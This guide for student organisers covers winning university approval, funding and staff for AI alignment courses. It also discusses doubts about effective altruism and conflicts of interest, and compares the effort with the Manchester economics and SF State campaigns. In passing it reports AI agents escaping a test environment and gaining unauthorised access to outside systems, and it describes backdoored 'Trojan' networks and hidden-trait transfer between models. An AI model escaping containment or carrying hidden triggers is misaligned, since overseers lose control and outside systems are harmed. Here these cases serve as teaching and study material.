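The week from 30 March to 6 April allows time for one small correction. If the committee asks for a new syllabus or another department objects, the proposal will probably miss the cut-off. UC Irvine's *Course Approval Deadlines* explains that staff move a late proposal to a later term, so the work isn't wasted. The course could run as a special topic again in autumn 2029 if the university's limit allows it. The permanent version could also move to spring. MIT reviews spring-only subjects in the preceding September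 and October, so under MIT's timetable it could start in early 2030 instead of autumn 2029.

Organisers who want to offer credit sooner can run a student-taught course while they wait. Berkeley's deadline for proposing one is a month before teaching ends in the preceding term. Individual departments may set earlier deadlines, and the physics department's is a month before the university's, with no exceptions. A group that finds a sponsor in September could therefore teach for credit in January, 20 months before the official course in this calendar has its own number.

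## Answering doubts about the subject and its organisers

A proposal can have the right forms, hours and dates and still fail because people in the department distrust the subject or the students proposing it. Many of their doubts are reasonable. The champion will have to respond to them in a meeting, probably without the organisers, so the organisers should work out beforehand which doubts they can answer and which they should concede.

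### Is the subject too speculative to teach?

Departments mostly teach methods and results that other researchers have checked. Much of the early writing on alignment instead appeared on forums, where authors revised their posts in response to comments. Paul Edwards of Stanford found the posts very readable but told the Washington Post in 2023 that they bypassed expert vetting, as if "the academic world is being cut out". A sceptic could add that nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so a teacher can't mark a student's prediction about it right or wrong.

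The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, designed a course with this objection in mind when student groups still relied heavily on AGI Safety Fundamentals. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, no earlier course had the lectures, readings and assignments of a normal university course. Most existing material also assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Dan Hendrycks spent eight months building the course for machine learning (ML) researchers who might be less open to this idea.

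Introduction to ML Safety left out any line of research that didn't yet involve experiments on machine learning systems. After a review of deep learning, it borrowed from safety engineering, teaching students to divide a risk into a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it. Later sections covered attacks on models, ways of monitoring them, honesty, and the use of AI in cyberdefence. In one of the five programming assignments, students looked for Trojans, networks that behave normally until they receive a particular input. The introduction mentioned existential risk, but the full arguments came only in the last of the seven sections. The final assignment encouraged students to judge those arguments for themselves.

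A professor who rejected the last section could still have taught and marked nearly all of the rest. But the emphasis on experiments left the course with the least material on what seemed the most important part of the subject. Hendrycks had to postpone the lecture on preventing models from seeking power because so little experimental work existed, even though power-seeking is one of the main reasons people worry about advanced AI.

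Researchers have since found much more to test, including emergent misalignment, the subject of Harvard's entrance assignment. In a final project in Harvard's collection, one team examined subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits from data that seems unrelated to them. For example, a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers produced by a model with that preference. Classes can also study real incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Even Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, a Stanford Review article hostile to the AI safety movement, treats the escape as fact. The escape doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction, but a class can analyse it much as engineers analyse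 a bridge collapse.

The claim that the field has no evidence is therefore out of date, though its literature is still far from settled. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow at Harvard, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked". He thinks universities should find out when such results break down. That is a good reason to build a course on replication rather than present last year's findings as established.

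Forecasts are the hardest part to defend. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in *34th Street*, a University of Pennsylvania student magazine, gives an example. In one study, forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6 per cent. A catastrophe meant that AI either killed more than half of humanity or pushed the world's average happiness score below four out of ten. A student organiser at Penn compared the result to a game in which two people each choose one of 13 numbers and half of everybody dies if they match. The comparison left out the milder outcome. Students could learn a lot from finding that mistake, but people who already agree with the conclusion may not look for it.

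### Recruitment for a movement

Effective altruism is a philosophical movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many of them regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and that many work at the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both the movement and campus AI safety groups. A department may therefore suspect that a course is meant to recruit for the movement.

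The best evidence for this suspicion comes from the organisers. In 2022 Gabriel Mukobi published a plan for Stanford's group to "funnel" the most promising students towards work in the field. The group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because of the risk to its reputation. That September, Mukobi's email advertising the group's for-credit seminar mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, the movement's concern with people in the far future. A seminar on AI safety doesn't need to discuss either, so the omission may have been innocent. But a professor who read the plan and was then asked for sponsorship would have had good reason to ask questions.

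Some former insiders felt uncomfortable too. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, told 34th Street Magazine that the mentors the movement supplied were "proselytize-y". Lin found it hard to introduce the ideas without implying that students should choose their careers based on them, and resigned. Samuel Ratnam, who went on to do alignment research, said the worksheets on a fellowship for secondary school students seemed to "indoctrinate you into an ideology". Neither was describing a credited alignment course, where a department can object to the worksheets, but a department would still want to keep this kind of pressure out of its classrooms.

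The association with effective altruism has since become a political liability. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini describe such attacks as a way to discredit wider concern about AI before it leads to regulation. Wang traces the organisers of an open letter on slowing AI development to the movement through old forum accounts, past jobs and political donations. These links show that people in a small field know and fund one another. They are very little evidence of whether the letter was right or a syllabus is sound, though they could still worry a dean. Concern about AI has also spread far beyond the movement, which its critics have to explain. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

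Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy responded to the 2023 press coverage in a comment under Lizka's (2023) forum post, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He wrote that less than 5 per cent of the organisation's AI spending had gone to student activities, and that a typical group spent its grant on food, books and an annual retreat. This corrects the impression that most organisers were highly paid, but even a small grant could influence what a group teaches. Mukobi was more conciliatory when told that some people found the movement cultish, and said the concern was understandable.

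Students at Harvard set up a separate AI safety group even though the university already had outreach based on effective altruism. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* reports as good news that nearly all of the group's 15 or so active members were seriously considering careers in AI safety. Separation changes less than it might seem to, because a group can drop every connection with effective altruism and still judge itself by how many people it recruits.

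### Whether a syllabus leaves room for disagreement

Eleni Angelou faced a version of this doubt in 2023 after publishing the syllabus for a philosophy course on AI risk. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 15-week course for students who might know nothing about AI, philosophy or effective altruism. They would begin with how AI works, then cover possible catastrophes, machine consciousness and what people owe to future generations. Technical alignment and regulation had one week each at the end. Angelou also planned to recommend the AI Safety Fundamentals course late in the semester, and hoped some students would consider a career in safety research.

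One commenter, who expected to agree with Angelou most of the time, asked whether the course would acknowledge that some people disagree "very vigorously" with its positions. Nearly all the required reading seemed to come from one intellectual community. The commenter wanted students to be able to distinguish between facts that almost nobody disputes, views the teacher holds firmly but colleagues might think crazy, and the teacher's best guesses.

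Another reader suggested including articles by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger. Others objected that a critic's influence doesn't make the argument good, and that assigning weak criticism for students to refute feels like "gloating". One of them proposed stronger criticisms, such as the possibility that even a superintelligence would have too little leverage over the world to become much more powerful than people. A course should probably use the best criticism it can find and mention the famous critics briefly, so students know the dispute exists.

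The syllabus had some variety, with readings that included a taxonomy of the risks from language models and Daniel Dennett on why machine consciousness is the wrong question. But the week on duties to the future had readings by William MacAskill, Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith, and none by a critic of longtermism. A reviewer could ask the organisers to add one, which would be easier to address than a general complaint about bias.

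The same commenter asked whether the course's title, Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future, would mislead students. Angelou explained that the department sets the title and lets each teacher choose the focus, and that students had seen a description before enrolling. A group proposing a course can go further by telling the department who funds it and keeping career advice out of class time. The teacher may still hope that some students join the field, as most chemistry professors probably hope some of their students become chemists. The department should focus on whether students who leave unconvinced are treated fairly and can get the same grade as those who are convinced.

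### Teachers and funders with interests

Boaz Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that there was "obviously a potential conflict of interest" in teaching the Harvard course while belonging to OpenAI's alignment team. The conflict could affect the course even if he didn't mean to favour his employer. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and he knew its methods best, including the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's work could easily take up more of the course than it would under a teacher from elsewhere.

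Barak tried to vary the speakers. Of his seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI, three were from Anthropic and one was from Google DeepMind. The others were from METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. One reader, Aaron Scher, was surprised that Barak found outside speakers harder to get, since other programmes had managed to get them. Barak replied with this list of guests and said that he also knew more about which OpenAI speakers would suit the class.

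Four of the seven people on the list worked for OpenAI's competitors, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the course simply promoted OpenAI. But the other three belonged to the same small research community. A critic who thinks the whole field asks the wrong questions would have added more variety than a researcher from another company.

In Harvard's evaluation, the student who complained that the course treated industry research as gospel also objected that posting nearly every session on YouTube would discourage controversial discussion. Still, 27 of the 29 students who answered agreed that they were comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. That is reassuring about the atmosphere, but students new to a subject can't easily tell which arguments a teacher has left out.

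Readers of Rinberg's account disagreed about the connection between Barak's course and OpenAI. One noted that OpenAI hopes to build AI that can improve itself, considered this extremely dangerous, and feared that courses like Barak's would dismiss such worries. The course did include a session on AI systems that help build their successors. Another reader thought the connection was acceptable if the teacher makes clear that many reasonable people find the AI companies' behaviour highly irresponsible. This reader was more troubled that computer science departments rarely choose people with the strongest concerns to teach.

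Funders can have interests too. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach and supplied one of Barak's guests. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A funder in this position wants to prevent catastrophes but also has more to give if AI companies prosper. A teacher who works at one of those companies may be tempted to play down the risks. These interests can push a course in different directions, so a department can't correct for them as if they were a single bias.

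Interests also change. Open Philanthropy began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The wife and brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, later helped to found the company. Teachers should therefore declare their jobs, their investments and any outside money for the course on the syllabus each year. A colleague with no ties to AI companies could review the readings and the guest list, and funders should have no say in either. If the department excluded everyone with a connection, it would lose many of the people who know the subject best, so some of this doubt will probably remain.

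### Overlap with ethics and machine learning courses

A department with an AI ethics course and several machine learning courses may see no need for one on alignment. Gertler inadvertently supported this view when he defended Open Philanthropy. He argued that biased algorithms and much more extreme harms both stem from the difficulty of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend, and that the same safeguards may help with both. If he is right, students could learn about both in one course.

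The teacher of the ethics course may not welcome an alignment module. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, says the debate over catastrophic risk has "hijacked" the conversation. She and other critics want more attention to present harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. A few weeks on loss of control would have to replace other material, and a teacher who agrees with Gebru would see this as another case of catastrophic risk displacing other concerns. Organisers should talk to that teacher before they propose a module to anyone else.

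The case for a separate course is that it gives students more depth and practice. Barak called even his semester-long course a "tasting menu", because many of its topics deserved courses of their own. A three-week module would have room for perhaps one of the five programming assignments in Introduction to ML Safety. One of Barak's students, who arrived interested in algorithmic bias, environmental impact and privacy, found the technical approach to safety eye-opening and said it clarified how the research relates to those concerns. This is only one student, but it suggests that someone who knows the usual topics of an ethics course can still find most of an alignment course new.

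Teaching AI risk as a module in a broader course can help students weigh it against other risks. Stanford's class on human extinction covers AI alongside pandemics, climate change and nuclear winter. Its two teachers also disagree about how much AI matters, which is rare in courses devoted to alignment. By 2023 Steve Luby had reordered the AI lessons to emphasise the imminent risks, while Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI.

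Comparing the proposed weekly topics with existing syllabuses is the quickest way to settle the question. A machine learning course may well cover adversarial attacks and anomaly detection, which are both topics in Introduction to ML Safety. It is less likely to cover that course's other topics, such as accident models, Trojans or the difference between an honest model and an accurate one. If only three or four weeks are new, the organisers should ask for a module. They should also care about where it is taught, because a department that sends a subject elsewhere can leave its own teaching unchanged. Economics students at Manchester complained about this in 2014.

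### A refusal in economics at Manchester

*Crash and learn* (Pilling, 2016) reports that seven undergraduates met at the University of Manchester's student union in November 2012 to discuss what they thought was wrong with their economics teaching. Joe Earle, who became their spokesman, recalled that nobody had mentioned the 2008 financial crisis in his first year. The group became the Post-Crash Economics Society and campaigned for a third-year module called Bubbles, Panics and Crashes, which would compare rival theories of financial crises.

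Sakir Devrim Yilmaz, a macroeconomics lecturer on a temporary contract, taught the module. Times Higher Education's *Bubble bursts on economist’s ‘alternative’ course* (2014) reports that the university asked Yilmaz to prepare it and then rejected it. Yilmaz and the society offered it anyway, in ten voluntary sessions outside normal hours, and by his count more than 50 students attended. A newspaper report, *Manchester University move to scrap banking crash module angers students* (2014), describes an official module that the department closed after a year. This description is probably wrong, because the students also called it an evening course that they wanted the university to adopt. The department seems to have refused to make a student-organised course official, and an alignment group risks the same outcome.

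In The Guardian's *Why UK universities shouldn't be hostile to alternative economic models* (2014), the students said they had the support of the heads of both economics degrees, the department's head of teaching and 245 students, about one in five of those studying economics. They blamed the refusal on a veto by "a few lecturers".

The university's stated reason, given by a spokesman, was that the module "did not fit well" with the macroeconomics curriculum. According to the students, some academics thought alternative theories weren't rigorous or scientific. At an early meeting of the society, Ken Clark, then joint head of economics, had compared economists outside the mainstream to pedlars of leeches and homeopathy. The university evidently accepted financial crises as a subject, since it offered economics students a module on them in its business school and two on global capitalism in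 the politics department. The students replied that rival theories belonged in the economics department, where they could challenge its assumptions.

Pontus Rendahl, a Cambridge economist, made a more careful case against them, arguing that beginners need simple models first and that giving rival schools equal weight would be like treating creationism as an alternative to natural selection. This objection applies less to an alignment course because it mostly uses machine learning methods and doesn't require a department to teach rival ones.

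Staffing was a separate problem. Even if the department had approved Bubbles, Panics and Crashes, it would have needed a new teacher within months, because Yilmaz's contract was due to end that summer and the university didn't renew it. Colleagues on permanent contracts would take over his regular teaching, and permanent staff would also teach a module on alternative approaches planned for September 2015. The university didn't give staffing as its reason for rejecting Bubbles, Panics and Crashes. There is also no proof that it let Yilmaz go because of the campaign, though he complained that some colleagues had been "very nasty".

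The two problems may have had the same cause. The students claimed that the department didn't replace non-mainstream economists who left, and hired people who could publish in a narrow range of journals. If they were right, earlier judgements about what counted as good economics had left almost no permanent staff who wanted to teach the module.

In March, before the refusal, the students asked classmates to delay completing the National Student Survey, which measures satisfaction at British universities. They kept campaigning after the refusal. Times Higher Education's *Economics degree course drops 21% in National Student Survey* (2014) reports that overall satisfaction with economics fell by seven percentage points, and by much more on the department's flagship degree. The society saw this as a sign of disappointment over the module. The university said the campaign itself might have lowered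 the scores, so the figures are poor evidence for either side.

The Post-Crash Economics Society published a report on the curriculum and helped build Rethinking Economics, a charity that linked more than 40 student groups by 2016. Earle also co-wrote the book *The Econocracy*. By then, Manchester was introducing broader modules, though Pilling judged them too late and still too narrow for the students who had begun the campaign. In *Our Story*, the society welcomes later additions, including a module on why mainstream economics neglects power, but says it does "not claim credit" for them.

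An alignment group that receives a refusal should ask the chair whether the department would run the syllabus if a permanent member of staff taught it, and whether it would let the proposed teacher offer a different syllabus. If only the first answer is yes, the group needs another teacher, and rewriting the reading list won't help. If only the second is yes, the group should find out which weeks of the syllabus the department objected to. If both answers are no, that suggests the department has no room for the course at present, and the group can keep teaching it independently, as Yilmaz and the Manchester students did for ten sessions.

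## From one course to faculty posts and lasting programmes

The economics students at Manchester had a syllabus and an audience, but only a temporary lecturer to teach the course. A faculty post is the best protection against depending on temporary staff. The university pays the same person year after year, usually to research the subject as well as teach it, so a professor who skips the course one autumn can bring it back the next. Professors also train doctoral students, who can work as teaching assistants, and they vote on later hires.

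A research centre offers weaker protection. It has its own budget and usually a professor as director, and it can pay for a postdoc, a speaker series or summer research that no department would fund. But at most universities, a centre can't list courses itself and needs a department to list them. It also depends on the director's interest and on funding that often comes in two- or three-year grants.

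A faculty post or a centre doesn't guarantee an alignment course. A new professor may spend the first two years teaching introductory machine learning because the department doesn't have enough staff to teach it, and a centre can put all its money into research.

### How a department decides on a hire

In an American university, a department first needs permission from the dean or provost to fill a permanent position, called a line. A department usually gets one when somebody retires or leaves, or when enrolment has grown faster than the staff. The professors then argue about which field needs the position most, and a committee reads the applications. Departments tend to advertise in the autumn and interview in the winter, so about a year passes between approval and the new professor's first class.

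| Decision | Who makes it | What students can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line | The dean or provost | Enrolment and waiting-list figures, passed on by the chair |
| Search area | The department's professors | A short case that nobody on the staff can teach or supervise the subject |
| Choice of candidate | The search committee, then the professors and the dean | Comments on candidates' public talks, if the department collects them |
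| Outside money | A donor or foundation, with the dean's agreement | An introduction to the funder, made through a professor |

In faculty hiring, students have the best chance of influencing which research areas the job advertisement names. A department that is already hiring in machine learning can add "including the safety and alignment of AI systems" to its advertisement and still be free to hire someone in another area. Alignment researchers then know that they can apply, and the committee knows to take them seriously.

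Student demand is more likely to help a department get a new faculty post than to affect who fills it, so enrolment figures are less help than organisers may expect. The demand for Harvard's course would support a case for another alignment teacher, but a department chair could use the same figures to ask for another machine learning professor in any specialty. Research universities also choose among candidates mainly on their research.

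Outside money can create a faculty post that the university would not otherwise fund, but a permanent post requires a large gift. If a professor costs $220,000 a year, including benefits, and the university spends 4.5 per cent of an endowment annually, the donor would have to give about $4.9 million. A five-year grant would need only $1.1 million, but the university would have to pay from the sixth year, so the dean will treat the offer as a commitment of the university's own money. Doubts about a funder's interests also matter more for a post that may last thirty years than for one course.

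### No documented hire that students brought about

No university, or person it hired, is on record as crediting student demand for a faculty post in alignment. Students may still have influenced some hires without any public sign of it, because search committees keep their discussions private and universities' announcements of new professors describe their research. A job advertisement that followed a student petition, or a chair's later account of why the department chose the field, would be good evidence of whether students had an influence.

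Several professors who teach alignment, including Boaz Barak and Scott Niekum, came to it from subjects they already taught or researched. A group that wants alignment teaching to last will therefore probably get further by helping an existing professor move into the subject than by campaigning for a new post. Grants can help professors make that move.

### What the course development grants paid for

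Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a programme that paid academics to develop new courses. Academics in any country could apply, alone or together, with a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV. They could spend the money on summer salary, graduate assistants, release from other teaching and guest speakers (up to $10,000). A mid-career academic who needed salary or teaching release to make time for developing a course could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000.

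Grantees had to send a syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and a short account of how the teaching went. The foundation hoped they would teach the course at least three more times but didn't require it. It also didn't ask the department to promise anything, so a grant could pay for a good first version without making the course's future any more secure.

Alignment came first on the programme's list of topics, but only about four of the 17 past grants listed were for courses on alignment or the inner workings of trained models, including the courses at Utah and Illinois. At least eight were for courses about effective altruism or longtermism.

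In August 2023 the University of Utah received $31,773 for the computer scientist Daniel Brown to develop a course on human-AI alignment, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*. The course already existed. *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (Brown, 2022) set out a complete three-credit version for autumn 2022, with homework, quizzes and a research project. The 2023 syllabus (Brown, 2023) has the same course number and title, and that class first met on 21 August, the same month as the grant. The grant may have paid for improvements or for later versions, but no run after autumn 2023 is known.

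Most of Brown's 2023 schedule covered robots and other systems that learn from human demonstrations, corrections and preferences. One class was about existential risk, and another was about verifying whether a system's values match a person's. Brown also received $140,000 from Open Philanthropy, more than four times the course grant, for research on verifying AI systems. The research grant may do more for alignment teaching at Utah in the long run, because it gives Brown a reason to keep working on the subject.

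Open Philanthropy gave $27,555 towards a Princeton undergraduate seminar on longtermism and existential risk by the philosopher Adam Elga and a colleague, Calvin Baker. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development* dates the award to September 2022. The seminar ran in autumn 2023 as PHI 356, with one week on advanced AI. Baker hoped to teach it again, but Elga's Princeton course list includes it only once.

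Some of the seminar's material stayed in a course the department already offered. Elga (2025) gave three weeks of *Philosophical Foundations of Probability and Decision Theory* to longtermism and kept many of the seminar's readings. That course had run in 2019 and 2023, so it didn't depend on the grant or on Baker. But Elga kept only the parts that suited decision theory and left out the week on AI. Organisers who agree to a module instead of a course also risk losing material that doesn't suit the host course.

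In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois $58,141, the largest of the three grants. The money was for Ben Levinstein to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course on alignment and other topics shared by computer science and philosophy. Coefficient Giving links to a syllabus, so Levinstein at least planned the course in detail. It is unconfirmed whether the course ran, or how often.

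None of the three courses is known to have run three times after its grant. Old class schedules might show more runs, and three courses are too few to judge the whole programme. Professors were also creating similar courses without the foundation's money. The foundation lists eight courses it didn't fund but would have been glad to, including Stanford's class on human extinction and a course by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

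The grants were small compared with some of the funding available to students. The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023 that a new Open Philanthropy fellowship could pay a student leader as much as $80,000 a year, plus tens of thousands in expenses. That maximum annual pay was about $20,000 more than the Utah and Princeton grants combined.

### What funders offer in 2026

Coefficient Giving has closed the course development programme "for the foreseeable future", but it still funds teaching in other ways. In March 2026 its call for programmes and events covered courses and seminars, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington. The call had no fixed deadline and included projects on global catastrophic risk and effective altruism. The same month, the UC Santa Cruz office that deals with foundations told science faculty about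 a separate call for projects that help people start working on the risks of very powerful AI. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) invites letters of interest, which take much less work than full proposals.

In the comments under *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving made a more specific offer, inviting faculty and graduate students at research universities to run their own version of Barak's seminar and fill in an interest form. The grantmaker said the foundation "may be able to help with administrative costs", which is vaguer than the old programme and doesn't mention salary or release from teaching. The offer would suit a professor who already has a free teaching slot and needs money for computing or an assistant. A doctoral student could also contact the foundation, but someone would still have to persuade the department to list the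 course.

Before a professor applies for any of this money, the organisers should ask the chair what will happen to the course when the money runs out. If the chair agrees to schedule it for two more years with a named teacher, the course will have more security than the Utah or Princeton grant required. The chair may still accept the grant without being willing to discuss this, but the group should then plan for the course to run only once.

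### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

Students had a documented part in setting up Stanford's centre, though the professors' teaching came first. Before Paul Edwards moved to Stanford, Steve Luby wrote to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had never met Luby but agreed at once. By its second year the course had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

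The first class attracted more interest than Luby expected. He recalled that someone from the effective altruism group, "maybe Kuhan", then contacted him, and that Open Philanthropy did too. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was president of Stanford Effective Altruism. The newspaper later amended its article to say that Jeyapragasan had helped design the initiative with others and had not connected the professors with their funder. Luby and Edwards became the initiative's leaders when it opened in May 2020.

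The initiative offered undergraduates $7,500 each for summer research and expected to support 10 to 20 projects. Climate change was the most common topic in the applications, which also covered nuclear policy and bioengineering. Student enthusiasm for the centre therefore did not yet show demand for teaching on AI alignment.

A first grant of $250,000 came in December 2019, five months before the launch, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. A later Open Philanthropy grant provided $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, careers support, speakers and help for faculty.

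According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*, the extinction class also led to a specialisation called Catastrophic Risks and Solutions within the science, technology and society degree. As director of the degree programme, Edwards was well placed to create the specialisation. It includes risks that don't threaten the whole world, such as a large earthquake in the Bay Area, which probably makes it useful to more students.

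In its early days, the initiative hoped to host a postdoc on existential risk and support new courses on subjects including unaligned AI, according to Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. Max Lamparth later held a fellowship at the initiative and created CS 120, an official alignment course. This route from student organising to CS 120 is better documented than the one through Gabriel Mukobi's seminar, because a student leader, Jeyapragasan, helped design the initiative that supported Lamparth. It is still indirect, because Jeyapragasan worked on a broad research programme two years before Mukobi's seminar, and nobody has credited Jeyapragasan with the idea of an alignment course.

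The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative is still active. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) announced a day of talks on 3 April, with all in-person places taken in advance. The initiative also still lists the extinction class, formerly THINK 65 and now COLLEGE 107. Two permanent professors started that class, and it has continued, while CS 120, which depended on a fellow, is in doubt, even though the same centre supported the teachers of both.

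### Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory

The laboratory at the University of Chicago began when the physics professor Daniel Holz's interests changed. After a series of discoveries about black holes and gravitational waves, he felt low and "wanted to do something that felt relevant", he told the writer Rivka Galchen. He and the sociologist James Evans taught a course called Are We Doomed? online in spring 2021 and later repeated it in person. For the final project, students made an object that might belong to the future they had imagined, and one produced a recipe for clean water.

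The University of Chicago Magazine described the course as a sort of proving ground for the laboratory, which was still being planned. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* says Holz founded the laboratory, but dates this to only a few years after 2012. The University of Chicago Magazine is more likely to be right about the date, since it describes the laboratory as still only planned after the class had run. Holz was the laboratory's director by the time he and Evans repeated the course, as UChicago News' *'Are We Doomed?' class debates end of world* reports.

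Much of the documented funding is for a summer fellowship in which undergraduates and graduate students do their own research. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* records $285,000 for it in May 2023, after support in June 2022. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* records two more grants in May 2025, totalling $380,800. The University of Chicago received $244,728 of this, and the rest went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit.

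Students may have helped to start a summer programme under the laboratory's former name, the Chicago School of Existential Risk, but none of these accounts credits them. The accounts credit Holz with the idea for the course and with founding the laboratory. No official alignment course is known to have followed. The May 2025 grants are the latest firmly dated evidence that the laboratory was operating, so anyone citing it as a lasting programme should first check whether the fellowship ran in 2026.

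### A funded centre beside a student group at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* describes a centre that tries to anticipate problems AI systems don't yet have. The centre accepts that experiments on real systems were an important advance, but warns that people who study only today's systems may miss dangers that appear later. It therefore pursues theory that draws on those experiments.

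Coefficient Giving funds the centre, whose home page links to a student group, the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative. The link shows that the centre knows about the group and is happy to send people to it, but not that students asked for the centre. The page doesn't name a founder or mention students when it describes the centre's purpose. Coefficient Giving supports many campus groups and research projects, which is enough to explain why a student group and a centre might both appear at one university.

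The centre's website has sections for events, publications and people but none for courses. Organisers at Carnegie Mellon would still have to find a department and a teacher, though researchers who work on alignment full-time are an obvious group to ask. In France, by contrast, CeSIA sends its own staff to teach in universities.

### How students won a department of Black studies

Black students at San Francisco State College turned their own teaching into permanent posts. In the 1960s, students designed and taught courses in the college's Experimental College. Black students built a Black studies curriculum there, and in 1966 they formally began trying to bring the subject into the rest of the institution, because they wanted more independence and recognition than a student-run programme could give them.

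Members of the Black Student Union already had years of teaching experience and were tutoring hundreds of children in two San Francisco neighbourhoods, according to an interview in San Francisco Bay View's *1968* (2018). The administration was threatening to withdraw money from the tutoring programmes even though they worked. The college then dismissed George Murray, an English instructor and the Black Panther Party's minister of education, after a speech against the Vietnam War.

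The strike lasted from November 1968 to March 1969. *TWLF announces strike* recounts that the strikers demanded Murray's reinstatement and an ethnic studies programme, and that many were arrested or suffered violence. The administration eventually agreed to form a College of Ethnic Studies. SF State's *1968 Student Strike Classroom* dates the Department of Black Studies to 1968 but also says it came after the strike, so the university may have approved it before the strike ended.

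This is much stronger evidence of student influence than there is for any alignment course. The students had taught the subject and formally asked for it, and the university connects the department with the strike. But student teaching alone had not been enough. The strike began two years after the formal request, and the administration gave way only after months of disruption.

### Why many Black studies programmes lasted

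The sociologist Fabio Rojas (2016) argues in *Activism and the Academy* that protest worked, particularly when it was non-violent, but that universities accepted only some of what the protesters wanted. They rejected proposals for local communities to control the programmes. Some activists founded independent colleges instead, including Malcolm X University in North Carolina and Nairobi College in Palo Alto, but none lasted more than a few years.

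Most of the programmes inside universities survived. Rojas attributes this to the way they adapted, by drawing on history, literature and the social sciences and often sharing professors with other departments. The change was hard on some of the founders, and many activists who became early Black studies professors failed to get tenure, the permanent status that American universities usually grant or refuse after about six years.

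SF State counts more than 600 programmes and departments founded between 1969 and 1973, while New Books Network's summary of Rojas's book, *From Black Power to Black Studies*, gives more than a hundred degree programmes today. If both figures counted the same thing, most programmes would have closed, which contradicts Rojas. The larger figure probably includes many programmes that never offered a degree. A programme can survive for decades without offering a degree or having many professors of its own.

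Besides teaching and doing research, the programmes supported students, introduced others to African American culture and helped universities that wanted a more diverse faculty. A dean who closed one would have lost all of this. The Ford Foundation also used its money to try to shape the new field, much as Coefficient Giving now has a say in which alignment projects can grow.

### Where the comparison with alignment fails

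Alignment groups have far less support than the San Francisco strike had. Students who would attend an eight-week reading group are unlikely to risk arrest for a course, and no larger campus movement is demanding professors in the subject. Rojas's finding that protest works is therefore of little use to their organisers. The economics students at Manchester campaigned hard, but the department still refused them.

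Alignment also needs its own department less than Black studies did. Black studies had to establish itself as a subject in universities that had mostly ignored it, while much of alignment already counts as machine learning. Daniel Brown could teach it in an ordinary computer science course at Utah. This makes approval easier, but a department can also claim to cover alignment by hiring someone who works on a related problem and never teaches the parts that worried the students.

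The job market is also different. Early Black studies programmes had people who wanted to stay but couldn't get tenure. Alignment researchers, however, can earn far more at AI companies than at universities, so a department that gets a new faculty post may struggle to fill it. The best candidates may not apply, or may want to keep a part-time job at a company, as Barak does.

Rojas's account of joint appointments is probably the most useful part for organisers. A computer science department may not want to devote a whole faculty post to alignment, and a philosophy department may not have a post available, but the two could share a professor who teaches for both. Organisers should ask both chairs before either department has chosen the field for its next hire. The chairs would need to agree in writing which department schedules the alignment course and which leads the tenure review, because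 a professor in two departments can easily end up with two sets of duties and no time for the course that justified the post.

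## Keeping the course going when its organisers graduate

Few groups will have a faculty post or a centre supporting them by the time their first organisers graduate. In a small student-taught course, one person may lead the sessions, keep the slides in a personal account, know which form is due in November and be the only student the faculty sponsor has met. When that person graduates, the course loses its teacher, materials, knowledge of university procedure and the sponsor's trust. A capable successor can take over the teaching fairly quickly but will need longer to earn the trust of the sponsor, who agreed to answer for one student's work and now has to decide whether to do the same for a stranger.

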